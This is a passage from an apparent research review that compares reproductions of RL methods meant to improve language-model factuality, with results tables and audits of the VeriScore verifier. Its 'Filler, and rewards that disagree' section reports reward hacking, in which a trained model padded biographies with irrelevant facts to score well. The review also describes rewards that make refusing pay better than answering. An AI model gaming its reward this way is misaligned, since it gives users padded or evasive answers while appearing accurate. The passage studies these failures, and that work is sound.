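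The reward values make this outcome likely. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, ignoring the bonus for supported reasoning. Refusing earns 1, so the model should refuse unless p exceeds two thirds. Even with the full bonus, which raises a wrong answer from −1 to 0, p must exceed one half. On questions that a model answers correctly 2% of the time, refusing therefore earns more on average than guessing, with or without the bonus.

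Whether the policy learns this strategy depends on the training settings. Ren and colleagues describe a learning rate of 0.00001, but their released code uses 0.0001. At the higher learning rate, Amatya and colleagues saw refusals reach 98% to 100% during training, even after the cold start. At the lower learning rate, refusals reached about 97% without the cold start but stayed near 0.2% through all 150 steps with it.

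They also found that the released code passed the model's reasoning to the fact-checker without its opening tag. This formatting error cut extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response and left two fifths of responses with none. Fixing it did not prevent the collapse into refusals.

### Partial runs of FactGRPO and FAITH

The FactGRPO rerun used 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that ask for facts, compared with published gains of about 20 points on both. The number of supported claims fell on both tests. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they present this run as showing what a tenth of the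 training achieves.

For FAITH, the group ran four of the five training stages, leaving out the model that corrects answers from Wikipedia. PPO added 0.33 points of precision on average over four question sets, and precision rose on three of them. In Dong and colleagues' own results on Llama-3-8B, the full system averaged 74.3% precision on three of these sets, compared with 61.5% for plain fine-tuning. PPO contributed only 1.5 points of that difference, and most of the rest came from the supervised stage with the estimate in the prompt.

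The retrained FAITH model almost never refused, although its own estimator classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown to it. The published reward may explain this. Its uncertainty part depends only on the estimate for the question, so it adds the same amount whether the model guesses or declines. The other part rewards matching the reference answer, which a refusal can't do. The supervised stage also trained the model to give the reference answer to every question, known or unknown.

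Amatya and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all five methods about differences between their papers and their code. Only the FAITH group had replied by publication. It supplied the data for the missing stage and confirmed that it had lost the matching configuration for Llama-3.

### One model and four tests

Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adjusting only a rank-32 adapter (a small set of added weights). They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The figures are percentages of all questions, except in the fourth column.

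| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | SimpleQA accuracy when attempted | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 21.5 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

No method produced significantly more correct answers than the untrained model on either test, and FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA.

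FLAME seems to raise accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions by 3.4 percentage points. The untrained model attempted 188 questions and got 34 right, while FLAME's model attempted 149 and got 32 right. FLAME's model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones, so it chose reasonably well which questions to decline but did not answer more questions correctly.

FactGRPO's model, by contrast, attempted more questions than the untrained model. It attempted 586 and got 52 right, which was 18 more correct answers than the untrained model gave, but also about 380 more wrong ones. FAITH's model attempted every question and got 951 wrong, compared with 154 for the untrained model.

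The long-answer tests used VeriScore with ten web search results per claim. On Alpaca-Fact, no method significantly improved precision or F1@K. The next table covers 490 biographies. In the last two columns, a claim counts only if a language model also judged it relevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
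| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH's model has the highest precision but a low F1@20 because it writes almost nothing. Its biographies average three words, down from 274 for the untrained model, and contain 0.4 supported claims. The most likely cause is the short reference answers in its training data. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because *FAITH* presents the method as general factuality training. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so the biography result mainly shows that the method does not transfer to long answers.

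FactGRPO's increase of 0.017 in F1@20 is the only other significant gain, and it was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23. Compared with the untrained model, the FactGRPO model wrote 1.9 fewer supported claims per biography and only 0.3 fewer unsupported ones. F1@20 can still rise because it is an average over answers and gives no credit for supported claims beyond 20. A model can therefore score higher with fewer supported claims in total if they are spread more evenly across answers.

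FactAlign, the only method with sentence-level labels, had almost no effect on biographies. On Alpaca-Fact, the model trained with it wrote 18.1 supported claims per answer, compared with 19.9 for the untrained model.

Most of the gains and losses came from the supervised stage that four of the five pipelines start with. Adding preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and made no significant difference on any test. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning turned 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong.

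### Filler, and rewards that disagree

FactGRPO's reward counts every supported claim, and its relevance term adds at most 0.1. In an early run without that term, the trained model responded to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez by saying it did not know him, then explaining what garden designers do and listing some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward, close to the maximum. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. In a rerun with the relevance term, the model behaved much the same.

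Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. They show that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, and that 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contain some. The evidence that training caused the filler is weaker. Among the models that write full biographies, 36% is the lowest share (the range is 178 to 223 biographies out of 490), and the reward hardly rose during the 400 training steps. The run shows that the reward fails to discourage filler, which the other models also produce. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the reward have a bigger effect on padding in their own early experiments, but that effect may need longer training to appear.

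Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's very short answers. A model trained on a reward should at least score higher on it than the untrained model, but some trained models did not.

- FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers a slightly higher score than the FLAME model's.
- KnowRL's reward gave the KnowRL model almost the same score as the untrained model, and gave FLAME's model a higher one.
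- FactAlign's reward rated the FactAlign model's answers slightly higher than any others.
- FactGRPO's reward strongly favoured its own model, but only because every other model's answers lacked the required format and got −1.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favor length, format or brevity more than factual accuracy. The test also suggests a simpler reason for the missing gains, which is that some of these short runs barely raised the reward they were training on. Those runs could not show how a model behaves once it has learned to earn that reward.

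### How much the measurement changes the score

Several evaluation choices changed the scores more than training did. Among the models that write full answers, the largest gain in precision over the untrained model was 1.8 points. The table lists how much each choice changed the scores for the same answers.

| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only supported claims that address the prompt | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
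| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Grade short answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

The relevance filter can also change how the methods rank. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's model had the highest precision before filtering (62.4%, against 61.8% for the untrained model). After filtering, its precision was lower than the untrained model's (47.1% against 49.1%). VeriScore also credited bare song titles as claims in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, and counted near-identical claims about one activist separately.

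Changing the evidence has the largest effect. A person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and using it as the evidence moved the FLAME and FactGRPO models from below the untrained model to above it. The value of K matters because some researchers set it to the median number of claims among the models they compare, so adding a few models that give one-word answers lowers K and raises every model's recall. VeriScore isn't fully repeatable either. Two runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

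To measure VeriScore's accuracy, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing its verdicts. They saw each claim in context with the search results and judged only whether that evidence supported it. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Among those, VeriScore matched their verdict on 84%, and it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

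The relevance filter has a similar bias. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops in the table overstate the amount of filler. The filter's mistakes may also have affected FactGRPO's gain, which was significant only after filtering.

These error rates imply that the precision scores are too low. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography, or about 43%. If the audit's error rates apply to these claims, the search results support about 62% of them. This is a rough estimate, because the audit's sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, included claims from other tests, and left out the claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

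### What such errors would do as span penalties

Amatya and colleagues did not train a model with VeriScore's verdicts as span penalties, so the likely effect is inferred from their audit. Of every 100 claims in the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore rejects about 57, and at the audit's rate the evidence supports about 20 of those. It accepts the other 43, of which about one lacks support. More than a third of the penalties would fall on supported claims, while almost no unsupported claim would go unpenalized. BALTO's experiments with deliberate label errors found that false alarms do more damage than missed errors.

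The audit misses some of the true claims that a verifier would reject. The annotators could use only the search results they were given, so they marked a true claim as unsupported if the search had found nothing about it. Such claims are probably common for little-known people and minor events. The comparison with Wikipedia also suggests that verifiers reject true claims their sources don't mention, since a verifier limited to the subject's own article would reject three fifths of the claims that web search supports.

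These errors would fall more often on true details that few web pages mention, such as an obscure painter's first teacher. Penalizing every rejected claim would teach the policy to leave out such details and repeat widely published facts. Its measured precision would rise because it would make fewer true claims that the verifier wrongly rejects.

Whole-answer rewards contain the same mistakes, but GRPO compares answers within a group, which can cancel mistakes that affect every answer equally. A fixed penalty on each rejected span involves no such comparison and would make those claims less likely in every answer.

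One remedy is to penalize only claims that the evidence contradicts. FSPO's sentence scores do this, whereas RLFH also penalizes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. But this remedy would not penalize invented details about obscure subjects, which Binary RAR can also miss.

### What the study leaves open

The comparison covers one model with 8 billion parameters, four sets of English prompts and one training run per method, so the variation between runs is unknown. It trained rank-32 adapters, which limit how far training can change a model, while the original researchers sometimes trained all the weights. FactGRPO was trained for only a tenth of its published number of steps. A method may also have an effect that is too small for these tests to detect.

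FLAME's central idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but in this run the Llama-3.1 model learned from text that the larger Llama-2 model had written for the first reproduction. Lin and colleagues had tested a related mismatch by using DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer answers written with access to retrieved documents over its own. The model's biography score fell from 39.1 to 23.5, even though the preferred answers were more accurate. The common benchmark may therefore understate what FLAME can do.

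Amatya and colleagues did not retrain BALTO, RLFH, FSPO or RLFR. Their results give reason to doubt gains that rest on one verifier and one run, but they can't show whether penalizing the specific words that are wrong works better than scoring the whole answer, because no two of the five methods differ only in that respect. The direct evidence still comes from ablations that the RLFH, FSPO and BALTO teams ran on their own systems.

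The four tests also don't cover BALTO's claims, because its policies answer from documents in the prompt and none of the tests measures faithfulness to a supplied document. RLFR's largest gains need a monitor that interrupts the model as it writes, which the common benchmark can't include. RLFH would be the easiest to check with its full training, since its published runs took at most three hours on eight GPUs. Training the five methods for the common evaluation took about 140 GPU hours.
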